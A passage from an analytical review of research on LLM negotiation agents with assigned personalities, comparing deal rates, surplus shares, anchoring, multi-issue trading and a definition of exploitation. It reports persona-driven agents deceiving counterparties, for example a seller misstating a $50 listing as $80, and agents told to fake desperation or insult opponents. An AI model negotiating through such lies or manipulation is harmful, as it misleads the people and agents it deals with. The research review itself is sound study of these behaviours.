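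A correlation of .052 means the deal rate can rise by at most about eight percentage points between the most disagreeable sellers and the most agreeable. Over the same span, a correlation of −.262 corresponds to a drop in seller utility of about three quarters of a standard deviation. To convert that drop into a share, we can use figures from *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used the same method and collection of listings with a later version of GPT-4. Sellers in that study had an average utility of 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.36. If those figures apply here, a seller's utility would fall from roughly 0.5 at the disagreeable end to a little over 0.2 at the agreeable end. Eight extra deals per hundred negotiations would not make up for losing about half of one's share, unless hardly any negotiations succeeded otherwise.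 Agreeable GPT-4 sellers therefore very probably did worse on average across all negotiations, as well as in the deals they closed. For GPT-4 buyers, the loss on price was so small that the extra deals may have cancelled it.

In a closed deal over price, every dollar that an agreeable seller gives up goes to the buyer, so Huang and Hadfi can't be right to interpret the rise in joint utility with agreeableness as a benefit to both sides. Joint utility here is a version of the Nash product, which rises only if the concession moves the price towards the middle of the range, and that depends on which side was ahead. In the negotiations that Takenami and colleagues ran on Llama 3, buyers were well ahead, with an average utility of 0.42 against 0.15 for sellers. A more agreeable seller would make such a deal less even and a more agreeable buyer would make it more even, which matches the pattern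 in the table. On GPT-4, sellers were ahead by 0.37 to 0.20, which fits the rise in joint utility with agreeable sellers but not the small rise with agreeable buyers.

### Immoral, distrustful and stingy

The adjectives for low agreeableness included "distrustful", "immoral" and "stingy", and those for high agreeableness included "trustful", "moral" and "generous". "Stingy" and "generous" are close to instructions about price, and "immoral" goes beyond what most people mean by "disagreeable". In another sample dialogue, a very disagreeable seller has a stereo speaker listed at $50 but tells the buyer the price is $80. It then acts as if it is being robbed and settles for $60, which is still more than the listing price. Huang and Hadfi report this kind of deception in negotiations involving disagreeable agents.

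Some of the advantage of disagreeable sellers may therefore come from lying rather than from firmness. Keluskar and colleagues found that loaded adjectives exaggerate the effect of low agreeableness on whether agents reach a deal, and such adjectives may also exaggerate its effect on price. Each agent received only three adjectives per trait from a longer list, so many of the disagreeable sellers were never called immoral. Comparing them with the sellers who were would show how much that word contributed, but Huang and Hadfi do not report this comparison.

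Their analysis of tactics has a similar gap. They had the model label the strategy behind each message and found that assertive tactics went with higher utility for sellers (+0.23 in a regression) but lower utility for buyers (−0.11). But they did not assign the tactics at random. A buyer may turn assertive because the seller is already refusing to lower the price, in which case the assertiveness would be a response to the bad price rather than its cause.

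Later work also found that agreeable buyers concede more. In Han and colleagues' 2026 refund dispute, highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while buyers low in agreeableness stayed below 10% for most of the conversation.

### Seven personas in a buying-and-selling game

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* avoids the problem of invented limits by giving each agent a limit at the start. The seller knows that the item cost 40 units of a fictional currency, the buyer knows that it should pay at most 60, and they have ten turns to agree. The agents ran on six models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. Each agent took one of seven personas, including a control with no particular personality, and the researchers collected 1,737 games across the pairings. The table gives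 average prices and each side's share of the 20-unit surplus, calculated from those averages.

| Persona | Price when selling | Seller's share | Price when buying | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 80% | 46.38 | 68% |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 75% | 47.04 | 65% |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 58% | 49.04 | 55% |
| Control | 47.54 | 38% | 50.99 | 45% |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 38% | 46.74 | 66% |
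| Cooperative | 43.88 | 19% | 52.39 | 38% |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 18% | 52.33 | 38% |

The cooperative and altruistic personas, which the researchers built from high agreeableness, got the worst prices in both roles. Persona made about twice as much difference to sellers as to buyers. Both findings agree with Huang and Hadfi's results for GPT-4. Prices were highest when a competitive or cunning seller met an altruistic or cooperative buyer, and lower when the roles were reversed.

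Individual games were more lopsided than the averages suggest. The researchers counted a price above 50 as a win for the seller and a price below 50 as a win for the buyer. The average price was 59.53 when sellers won and 41.35 when buyers won, so one side usually took nearly everything. The control sellers' average of 47.54 mostly reflects a mixture of very good and very bad deals.

A "draw" could mean either a failed negotiation or a price of exactly 50, so the exact deal rates are unknown, but there were few draws. Competitive sellers had 9 in 249 games. Even if all nine were failures, these sellers closed 96% of their games and averaged at least 15 of the 20 units, including the failures. Altruistic sellers averaged less than 4 even if they never failed. In this game, the hard personas got a larger share and lost almost no deals.

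These results differ sharply from those of Keluskar and colleagues, whose disagreeable agents almost never reached a deal. Both sides in their experiment had the hostile persona, but that explains only part of the difference. The other experiment used seven personas in roughly equal numbers, so a competitive seller met a competitive buyer in about 36 games. Even if all nine draws were failed negotiations between such pairs, at least three quarters of those games must have ended in a deal or a draw at 50. The wording of the personas seems a better explanation. An agent told to be "very uncooperative" and "very distrustful" has reasons to refuse any deal, while one told to beat its opponent on price can only do so by closing a deal. Hard bargaining and disagreeableness overlap, but a principal can ask for the first without the second.

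At least one of the prompts seems to have been written for the wrong role. In a sample game, the desperate seller is told to plead to reduce what it has to spend, which makes sense only for a buyer. If the other desperate sellers had the same text, that would explain why desperation helped buyers a great deal in the table but didn't help sellers at all.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the persona. Averaged over all personas, sellers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 55.05 and sellers on Gemini 1.5 Flash got 40.07, which is almost exactly what the item cost them. That gap is wider than the gap between competitive and altruistic sellers.

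### Opening prices

Agreeableness might also cost an agent money through anchoring. Barry and Friedman's agreeable students were somewhat more prone to it, and Takenami and colleagues tested agents for the same tendency. Using 161 listings, they ran 322 negotiations per condition with each of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, again with random personalities. In one condition they told the seller to open above its target price. In another they also warned the buyer about this.

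Opening high worked for the seller on all four models, raising its average utility from 0.61 to 0.98 on GPT-4o and from 0.15 to 0.78 on Llama 3. When the buyer was warned, it recovered only part of its loss, and the seller's average utility on GPT-4o was still 0.92. In a negotiation over an apartment, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted $1,530. They settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when it opened at $2,750.

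Agreeable buyers were no more vulnerable to a high opening price than others. The correlation between a buyer's agreeableness and the utility it lost to a high opening price lay between −.051 and .057 on every model, and chance could easily produce figures of that size. If this is right, agreeable agents get worse prices because they concede more in general, not because high opening prices affect them more. The test was not very sensitive, though. With 322 negotiations, a correlation has to reach about .11 to be distinguishable from chance, and the whole effect of agreeableness on GPT-4 buyers in Huang and Hadfi's experiment was only half that.

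Anchoring seems to affect a seller's utility more than agreeableness does. Instructing a GPT-4 Turbo seller to open high raised its utility by about one and a half standard deviations. By the rough calculation above, going from the most agreeable GPT-4 seller to the most disagreeable raises utility by about half as much. Barry and Friedman found a similar pattern in people, whose targets mattered far more than their traits. A principal who wants a better price from a friendly agent could try giving it a more ambitious opening offer before making it less friendly.

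Models that reason at length before replying were better at resisting a high opening price. When warned, a buyer using OpenAI's o1 lost 0.20 of utility to the high opening, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost nothing on average when warned, while Qwen2.5 lost about 0.20. In the apartment example, the seller opened at $2,850. A warned GPT-4o buyer paid $2,400, while o1 got the price down to $1,950.

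### Satisfied buyers and successful conversations

Takenami and colleagues also had each agent fill in a 16-item questionnaire about its satisfaction with the negotiation. In 32 of 50 sampled GPT-4o cases, buyers gave more satisfied answers when they faced a high opening price, although high openings raised prices on average. These buyers had talked the seller down from a larger number, which can also give people the illusion of a better deal. An agent's report that a negotiation went well is therefore weak evidence about the price.

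Ratings of a conversation can mislead in a similar way. In *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues*, Cohen, Su and colleagues (2025) used Sotopia, a simulator in which characters with private goals talk to each other, to generate 8,686 price negotiations between GPT-4o-mini agents with different traits. They then applied causal-discovery methods, which try to infer from data which variables influence others. Agreeableness and extraversion raised the ratings for believability, knowledge gained and goal achievement.

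The finding that agreeable agents achieve their goals more fully need not contradict the other studies, because the goal was to strike a deal as well as to get close to a target price. An agent could therefore earn a better rating by closing more often on poor terms. The traits had no significant effect on Sotopia's separate rating for financial and material benefit. These ratings are compatible with agreeableness raising the deal rate and lowering the agent's share, but they cannot confirm either effect. The causal methods do not add much here, because Cohen and colleagues set the traits themselves and could have compared average prices directly.

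In a second experiment, using GPT-4o, simulated job candidates negotiated with an AI hiring manager over terms such as salary. More agreeable candidates rated the manager higher in a questionnaire afterwards. As with the anchored buyers, an employer can learn little from these ratings about who got the better contract.

### Why deal rate alone misjudges a negotiator

Deal rate is a popular measure of negotiating agents because it is easy to count. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, compared it with what agents earn, using a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. They had 13 models without personas each bargain over a price against a computer program instead of another language model. The program has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, and fixed formulas set the probabilities of its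 offers and replies. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them. Every model faced the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in results come from the models, not from tougher opponents.

Two thirds of the negotiations had prices that both sides could accept. The table gives the results of those negotiations for five of the models, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

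| Model | Deal rate | Share of surplus when it closes | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate of the 13 models but ranked twelfth in earnings. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, ranked twelfth in deal rate and second in earnings. Deal rates among current models are so close to 100% that nearly all the difference in earnings comes from the terms of the deals.

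A low deal rate is not a sign of tough bargaining either. GPT-4o-mini closed about half of its negotiations and still got the worst terms when it did close. A simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining way to its limit with each offer earned twice as much. Yet in the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where the product had a large profit margin, GPT-4o-mini's expected profit as a buyer was $2,782, compared with $2,059 for the much newer GPT-5.2. GPT-4o-mini reached that figure even though it failed to close 15.4% of deals and made others that the researchers class as irrational. A buyer who chose between the two models by deal rate in that setting would have rejected the more profitable one.

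Hard bargaining probably loses fewer deals in TERMS-Bench than it would elsewhere. The program walks away only after the first few rounds, and only from an offer beyond its limit. It may not accept an offer that leaves it a tiny gain, but it never ends the talks over one. A person might well walk away from such an offer, as many responders in the ultimatum game do. GLM-5.1's bargaining style lost it about five deals in a hundred against the program and could lose it more against people.

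Even without a persona, the models seem to concede more when the other side sounds friendly. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the program whose wording revealed its stance with versions whose wording revealed little. All 13 models earned less when the wording was informative, by 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus, although the extra information should have helped a careful negotiator. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models conceding too much in response to warm messages and handling pressure badly.

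In the remaining third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the right deal rate was zero. Twelve models never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed in 0.17% of cases. Scoring the models by a single deal rate over all 1,800 negotiations would have counted those refusals as failures and rewarded a model for accepting a loss. An agreeable persona might make models accept such losses more often, but Zhang and colleagues did not assign personas, and the agents in Huang and Hadfi's experiment had no limits to break.

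## The same personalities bargaining over one issue and over several

When two agents bargain only over price, every dollar an agreeable agent concedes goes to the other side. When they bargain over several issues, an agent may be able to concede something that it values little and its counterpart values a lot. An agent that concedes readily might then lose less, and could even gain if it gets something in return. Noh and Chang tested the same agent personalities in both kinds of bargaining. Their results fit this idea, but the two games differed in more than the number of issues.

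### Ten personalities and two games

The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo. There were ten personalities, each with a high or low level of one Big Five trait and a prompt listing facets of that trait. The highly agreeable agent sees others as honest, defers, and "yields under conflict". The disagreeable agent is cynical, guarded, aggressive and competitive, and "stretches truth". Words like "yields" and "competitive" come close to bargaining instructions. The disagreeable prompt also includes the word "rational", which has little to do with antagonism and could by itself encourage an agent to hold out for money.

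Every personality played every other, and a copy of itself, both opening and replying. Each of the 100 ordered pairings played ten games over $100 and five over a pile of ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes, for a total of 1,000 money games and 500 goods games. All games had a six-round limit.

An agent that rejected an offer made a counteroffer, with any argument it chose, and then wrote a private note about its strategy. The other agent saw everything except the note. All the agents had instructions to maximise their profit.

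In the goods game, the first player valued an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3, while the second valued them at $3, $2 and $1 respectively. Unlike most real negotiators, each agent knew both sets of values from the prompt, so neither had to find out what the other wanted.

### Trading crepes for apples

The whole pile is worth $60 to either player. If they halve every good, each gets five of everything, worth $30.

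Both players can do better from there. Suppose the first player swaps an apple for a crepe. Each player loses $1 and gains $3, so each is $2 better off. They can repeat this swap five times, until the first player has all the crepes and the second has all the apples. Each then has goods worth $40. This is a simple case of logrolling. Moving a banana can't make both players better off, because it only transfers $2 from one to the other.

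| Deal | First player | Second player | Sum | On the Pareto frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every good | $30 | $30 | $60 | No |
| Trade crepes for apples, halve the bananas | $40 | $40 | $80 | Yes |
| The same trade, but the first player takes every banana | $50 | $30 | $80 | Yes |
| First player gets a single crepe | $3 | $59 | $62 | Yes |

Tracing the whole Pareto frontier means starting with the second player holding everything and moving goods to the first player, in order of how little the second player loses for each dollar the first gains. The crepes move first, because each is worth $1 to the second player and $3 to the first. Once all ten have moved, the first player has $30 and the second has $50. The bananas are next. Each is worth $2 to both players, so moving them leaves the first player with $50 and the second with $30. The apples move last, because each is worth $3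 to the second player and only $1 to the first. Once they have all moved, the first player has $60 and the second has nothing.

On a graph with the first player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the second player's on the vertical axis, the frontier slopes gently down through the crepes, falls at 45 degrees through the bananas, and drops steeply through the apples. The combined payoff reaches its maximum of $80 only on the middle stretch.

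The last row of the table shows the deal that backward induction predicts for two purely self-interested players. The second player makes the final offer, and a crepe is the smallest concession it can make that the first player would prefer to nothing. The deal is extremely lopsided but efficient.

Noh and Chang describe only the middle stretch as the frontier. By that standard, an agent that takes nearly everything looks inefficient even though it is only greedy, which affects how they judge the disagreeable agents.

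### Who reached deals and who gained from them

The agents reached a deal in 64.3% of the money games and 89.0% of the goods games. In both kinds of game, the personalities with the fewest impasses had the highest average payoffs, counting each impasse as zero. Agreeable agents had the highest average payoff.

The order changes if we look only at games that ended in a deal. In the money game, agents low in agreeableness or low in openness earned the most in these games, although they also had the most impasses overall. In the goods game, the disagreeable agents were still near the top, but the highly agreeable and highly open agents earned about as much. Noh and Chang attribute this to cooperative agents making better use of the difference in valuations and so finding deals that were worth more.

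The gap was widest when the disagreeable agent bargained with the agreeable one over $100. The disagreeable agent took an average of $67 when it moved first and $59 when it moved second, which Noh and Chang call exploitation. It also did especially well against agents high in neuroticism or low in conscientiousness. The agreeable agent did not get more than any personality it faced. Backward induction predicts a large advantage for the player who moves second, so the disagreeable agent's higher share when moving first suggests that neither side made much use of the deadline.

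An impasse leaves both players with nothing, so in these head-to-head games the disagreeable agent also earned more on average than the agreeable one, however often they failed to agree. The agreeable agent must have earned its better overall average against other opponents. When the disagreeable agent moved first, it never reached a deal with a highly conscientious agent, an agent low in openness, or a copy of itself. The ranking by average payoff therefore depends on who else is playing. A disagreeable agent would probably do very well in a market full of agreeable agents, but it would earn next to nothing in one full of disagreeable agents. We can't learn much about which of these a real market would resemble from a tournament with equal numbers of ten personalities.

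When the agents bargained over goods instead of money, Noh and Chang found that results were much more even between the agreeable and disagreeable agents. They plot these games but do not state the average payoffs. The agreeable agent did best in deals near the maximum combined payoff, while the disagreeable agent's payoff depended less on how good the deal was for its opponent. Noh and Chang conclude that the disagreeable agent was less effective at moving towards the frontier.

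There is another way to read this. Two agents who sign the same deal are equally responsible for how wasteful it is. If the disagreeable agent always holds out for $40, the agreeable agent gets $40 from a deal worth $80 in total, but only $25 from a wasteful deal worth $65. The agreeable agent would then do well only in efficient deals, as in the plot, because it would bear the loss from waste.

### Refusing the last offer

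Of the 500 goods games, 130 went to the sixth and last round, and 64 of those ended with a refusal. The second player makes the sixth offer, so it was the first player who refused, giving up whatever was on offer and getting nothing for it. (The counts do not quite agree. With 64 refusals there can have been at most 436 deals, or 87.2%, and not 89.0%.)

Noh and Chang suggest that the agents refused out of spite. They also found that the first player slightly outperformed the second in many of the goods games, the opposite of what backward induction predicts. Agents low in agreeableness or openness instead earned more when they moved second, which Noh and Chang take as a possible sign of more rational play.

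Spite is plausible, since people also turn down poor offers in the ultimatum game. We could judge this better if we knew what the agents refused, because turning down a single crepe is very different from turning down goods worth $28. The procedure itself could also have produced some refusals. An agent had to write the exact words "I accept", and Noh and Chang counted any other answer as a rejection. They also told the agents that a player who rejects an offer moves on to a new round and makes a counteroffer. They stated the six-round limit, but an agent that lost track of it may have rejected an offer as if it had another turn.

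The refusal rate of 49.2% also covers only the games that reached the last round. The pairs in those games had already rejected five offers, and such pairs are more stubborn than most. Measured against all 500 goods games, the rate is 13%.

Some agents refuse last offers less often. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) includes a ten-round repeated ultimatum game in which the average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9 out of 100. Refusals peaked at 19.0% in round seven and then dropped to around 2% by the end, even though the offers had become worse. These agents mostly stopped refusing when a refusal could no longer persuade the proposer to be more generous later, as it may in an early round.

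### Tone and toxicity

Noh and Chang also scored the agents' messages with Google's Perspective, a tool that rates the toxicity of text. Agents low in conscientiousness or high in neuroticism wrote the most toxic messages, and the other personalities scored much lower. The disagreeable agents drove the hardest bargains over money, so hard bargaining evidently did not require the most toxic language.

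A separate model rated each agent's text in the goods game on scales such as fair versus rational and submissive versus assertive. Agents that sounded fair had higher average payoffs, while agents that sounded rational earned more in the deals they closed. Assertive agents also tended to earn more. It is hard to tell whether tone affected payoffs or the reverse, because the ratings covered everything an agent wrote during the game, including its acceptance and its private notes, and an agent that is about to settle is likely to sound fairer than one whose negotiation is failing.

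### What else changed between the games

The difference in deal rates, 64.3% against 89.0%, is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The comparisons between particular personalities are much less reliable. Each ordered pairing had at most ten money games and five goods games, and Noh and Chang excluded games without a deal before comparing shares. The $67 and the $59 are therefore averages of at most ten games each, and probably fewer, since the disagreeable agent failed to agree so often. The finding that the goods game was more even between the two extremes is based on at most ten games in total.

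After converting payoffs to a common scale, Noh and Chang also report that almost all personalities earned more in the goods game. If they divided each payoff by the most a player could earn, $100 when splitting money and $60 in the goods game, part of this rise follows from the payoffs available in each game. When two players split $100, their scaled payoffs always average 0.5. In the goods game, halving everything also gives each player 0.5, but the full trade gives each 40/60, or 0.67. A player can therefore score higher on this scale without bargaining harder or more cleverly against its opponent.

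Even if the players traded perfectly, the higher deal rate alone would account for a little under half of the rise. With impasses counted as zero, the average in the money game is 0.643 × 0.5, or about 0.32. In the goods game, the average would be about 0.45 if the players always halved everything, and 0.59 if every deal reached the maximum combined payoff.

The common scale can also make an uneven deal look harmless. Suppose the players trade crepes for apples and the disagreeable agent then takes every banana. The payoffs are $50 and $30, or 0.83 and 0.50 when scaled. The agreeable agent could have had $30 by halving the pile, so its opponent has taken the whole $20 that trading created. But the agreeable agent seems to have lost nothing, because an even split of $100 would also give it a scaled payoff of 0.50.

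The prompts also differed in ways that could matter. Both contained a sample turn showing the format. In the money game, the sample agent demands $75, leaves $25 and says it won't accept a worse offer. In the goods game, it keeps six apples, five bananas and six crepes, a split of $34 to $26. Takenami and colleagues found that opening offers strongly affect outcomes, and an example in the prompt could easily affect the opening offers. If the agents copied the samples, they started much further apart in the money game, and we would expect more impasses in that game regardless of the number of issues. The goods sample is also a poor example of trading, since it divides the apples and the crepes in the same way.

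Noh and Chang also cleaned the data from the two games differently. After a deal over money, both agents had to state who got what, and Noh and Chang discarded the game if the answers didn't match. In the goods game, they corrected 20 doubtful records by hand and kept them. Discarding games that ended in an acceptance lowers the money game's deal rate, though they do not report how many they discarded.

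The biggest problem is that the goods game differed from the one-issue game in two ways. It had three issues, and its built-in opposed valuations left room for trade, so we cannot tell which difference raised the deal rate or protected the agreeable agent.

### Several issues without room for trade

A third game would help, in which both players valued apples at $1, bananas at $2 and crepes at $3. The pile would still be worth $60 to each player, but their payoffs would sum to $60 however they divided it. One player could gain only if the other lost, so every division would be on the frontier. This would be the same as the money game, except that the players would have to divide three kinds of goods.

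If the agents still agreed in about 89% of these games, the cause of the high agreement rate would be having several goods to divide, or something in the prompt. If the rate fell to around 64%, the opposed valuations would be the likely cause of the original rate. If the disagreeable agent again took two thirds of the value, we could conclude that trading had protected the agreeable agent in the original game. Noh and Chang recommend this kind of experiment and expect that the results may move towards those of the money game.

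*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) had already made a similar comparison, without personalities and mostly with models older than GPT-4 Turbo. Two copies of a model negotiated over one contested issue, two issues that both sides weighted the same way, or two issues that they weighted differently. The table shows how often they agreed.

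| Model | One issue | Two issues, same weights | Two issues, different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 35% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 43% | 35% |
| Google's chat-bison | 35% | 12% | 19% |
| Cohere's Command | 10% | 40% | 35% |

Adding a second issue made deals rarer for four of these five models, and giving the agents different weights, so that they had something to trade, did not reliably make deals more common again. When agents with different weights did agree, they averaged between 0.52 and 0.56 of their maximum payoff, compared with 0.50 when there was nothing to trade, so they captured little of the available gains. Individual entries in the table are imprecise because Davidson and colleagues ran few games of each kind, but the overall pattern is the opposite of what Noh and Chang found. A likely reason is that these agents could not see each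 other's payoffs, whereas the prompt in Noh and Chang's game made the best trade almost explicit.

More issues can make bargaining harder for people as well. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played a tenant negotiating with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven equally weighted lease terms. Their payoffs held steady up to three terms and fell after that. An agent may have less trouble keeping track of the terms, but this result is another reason not to assume that extra issues help by themselves.

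People seem to reach agreement more often when they value the goods differently. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) analyses negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls, with private values that researchers had assigned at random. There were always three kinds of goods, so only the values changed. The data are running totals that start with the most similar pairs of valuations, so the figures here come from subtraction. People agreed in 62% of the 85 negotiations where their values were most alike, and in 81% of the next 132. This supports Noh and Chang's view that the room for trade, and not just the number of goods, made agreement easier in their game.

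Agents on some models may depend less than people do on having room for trades that benefit both sides. *Game-theoretic LLM* also tested pairs of agents on 44 of the hardest cases, where the two sides valued the goods almost identically. Agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed in 95% of them, compared with 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for Claude 3 Opus. An experiment like Noh and Chang's on Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have found no difference in deal rates.

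### Agreeable agents in later multi-issue studies

Two studies from 2026 assigned personalities to agents in games with several issues, and in both of them agreeableness lowered an agent's own score.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the missing experiment. Simulated job candidates, high or low in agreeableness, negotiated a salary and a starting date with an AI hiring manager. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. In the zero-sum version, each side could earn up to 6,000 points from the salary and 2,400 from the date. In the other version, the date was worth only 800 points to the candidate, who could therefore accept a later start with little loss and ask for more salary in return.

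Agreeable candidates scored fewer points in both versions, and in the zero-sum version they also closed fewer deals. This suggests that bargaining over two issues does not protect an agreeable agent. The results also don't fit the pattern in which agreeable agents make up for worse terms by agreeing more often. Cohen and colleagues claim in their discussion section that agreeableness improved results in the version with room for trade, but their detailed results show lower points there. The evidence is fairly weak, because they estimated these effects with a causal-discovery method that gives no significance tests, and an AI evaluator scored the transcripts.

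The experiment also gave the candidates less to trade than it seems. The salary moved in steps of $5,000, each worth 1,500 points. From the middle of both ranges, pushing the date back as far as possible gives the manager another 1,200 points, which is not enough to make up for one salary step. The midpoint deal is therefore already on the frontier, unlike the equal split of apples, bananas and crepes. A cooperative candidate had little chance to show skill at finding trades, so its lower score there is weak evidence for or against Noh and Chang's explanation.

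In the refund dispute from Kwon and colleagues, the agents had to settle five issues and mostly received random priorities, which normally leaves some room for trade. The more agreeable agents still scored lower. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, having an agreeable partner raised an agent's score slightly more than its own agreeableness lowered it, which looks like a transfer from the agreeable agent to its partner. With GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the partner did not gain significantly, so some of what the agreeable agents gave up may have benefited neither side. However, Kwon and colleagues made an apology more important to the more agreeable agents, to match a pattern among people, so these agents differed in what they wanted as well as in how they bargained.

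### Whether agents find the trades

Noh and Chang's explanation requires agreeable agents to identify what the other side wants and use that information to make better deals. Later models are good at identifying what the other side wants but often get little in return.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, warranty and colour. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B and had no assigned personalities. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately.

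Agents gained little from knowing the other side's priorities. When only the seller knew them, the buyer's payoff rose and the seller's fell. Informed sellers often gave buyers what they wanted without asking for anything valuable in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined payoff rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal outcome counts as 1. The first price that either side named influenced the final deal far more than the agents' real priorities did.

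This behaviour resembles that of an agreeable negotiator, although nobody had told the agents to be agreeable. Logrolling requires understanding what the other side wants and getting something in return for conceding it. An agent that does only the first makes concessions for nothing. An agreeable persona might well increase this tendency in a complicated negotiation, even if it did no harm when there were only three goods and both sides knew all the values.

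Cosentino and colleagues then had the agents name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. A more thorough procedure in *Game-theoretic LLM* worked much better on the books, hats and balls. Before each offer, an agent estimated the other side's values, looked for the division that gave it the most without making either side prefer the other's share, and revised its estimate after a refusal. When both agents followed this procedure, they always agreed, and the share of negotiations ending on the Pareto frontier rose from 36% to 91% for Claude 3 Opus and from 41% to 86% for GPT-4o. These large gains came from changing how the agents searched for a deal, without changing their personalities. That game is far simpler than buying a car, though, so the procedure might not do as well with ten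 terms.

More recent models still rarely reach efficient deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested agents on 160 negotiation tasks and found that they reached agreement easily, but Claude reached an efficient deal in only 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Claude's agreements were also often lopsided. Each model reached a deal that was both efficient and reasonably even in only about 8% of tasks.

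## What counts as exploitation, and when it happens

Noh and Chang called it exploitation when a disagreeable agent took $67 of $100 from an agreeable one. The figure alone isn't enough to establish exploitation, because an agent can win $67 for reasons unrelated to the other agent's personality.

### A definition and a test

One agent exploits another when it gets a larger share because the other agent's cooperative disposition leads that agent to concede more than its position requires. An agent's position includes its reservation price and no-deal payoff, the order of moves, any deadline, what it knows, and what its principal wants. It does not include the opponent's stubbornness. If it did, an agent whose opponent refused to take less than 95% would be required to settle for 5%, and almost nothing would count as exploitation.

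An experimenter can test for exploitation by replacing the agent that did worse with a less cooperative one and rerunning the negotiation from the same positions. If the winner now gets less, either because the terms are worse or because the talks fail, its original share depended on the other agent's disposition. If it gets just as much, something else explains the original result.

Choosing the replacement is hard because a model with no persona is not neutral. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, twenty times each. All three averaged between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people. Questionnaires predict behaviour poorly, but if these models also bargain agreeably, a test that uses a model with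 no persona as the replacement will miss some exploitation.

### Unequal splits, hard bargaining, deception and exploitability

An unequal split can have many causes. One is hard bargaining, which means opening high, conceding slowly and being ready to walk away. It can win a large share from anyone who badly needs a deal, even if they are unfriendly. An agent may also get less because it runs on a weaker model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker seller agents lost up to 14% in profit compared with negotiations between equally matched agents. If an agent loses because it is confused, making it less friendly would not necessarily help.

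Deception means giving the other side a false belief. A seller with a convincing forged receipt could fool a suspicious buyer as easily as a trusting one, so a lie can succeed without exploitation. An agent can also exploit a soft opponent without lying, by asking for more.

The two probably overlapped in an early experiment. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena and told one GPT-4 agent to fake desperation and beg. This could raise its payoff by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4 agent. The plea was false, and it presumably worked by appealing to the other agent's sympathy. But Bianchi and colleagues did not try it on a less sympathetic opponent, so the gain may have come simply from the desperate agent asking for more. They also tested a "cunning" agent, told to insult and humiliate its opponent. It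 won 82% of the ultimatum games that had a winner, but it averaged about $49, much the same as an ordinary agent, because some of its games ended with no deal.

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much an opponent can gain from the player's departures from equilibrium. If the opponent earns *v* in equilibrium and could earn at most *b* against the player's actual strategy, the player's exploitability is *b* − *v*. In the six-round game over $100, backward induction gives the first player $1. Suppose the second player will always accept half the money but never less. The first player can then get $50, so the second player's exploitability is $49, even though most people would call an even split fair. Exploitability also measures the worst case, so a cooperative agent may be highly exploitable and never meet an opponent who takes advantage of it.

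*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (2026) applies this idea to agents in auctions, markets and public goods games, where the equilibria can be calculated exactly. The agents conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes. We would expect an exploitable agent to concede too much under pressure, but the measure also counts miscalculation and even generosity. In a standard public goods game, players can pay into a pot that benefits everyone, and a selfish player in equilibrium pays nothing. The measure therefore counts anyone who contributes as exploitable, even if the whole group ends up richer.

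### Three ways to win $67

Against the agreeable agent, Noh and Chang's disagreeable agent got $67 when it moved first and $59 when it moved second. If the effects of disposition and move order simply add up, its disposition earned it $13 more than an even split, and moving first earned it another $4. The two agents' positions were otherwise the same, and moving second should if anything have helped the agreeable agent, so nothing required it to settle for $33. When the disagreeable agent moved first against a copy of itself, it got nothing. These results fit the definition of exploitation, although the samples were very small.

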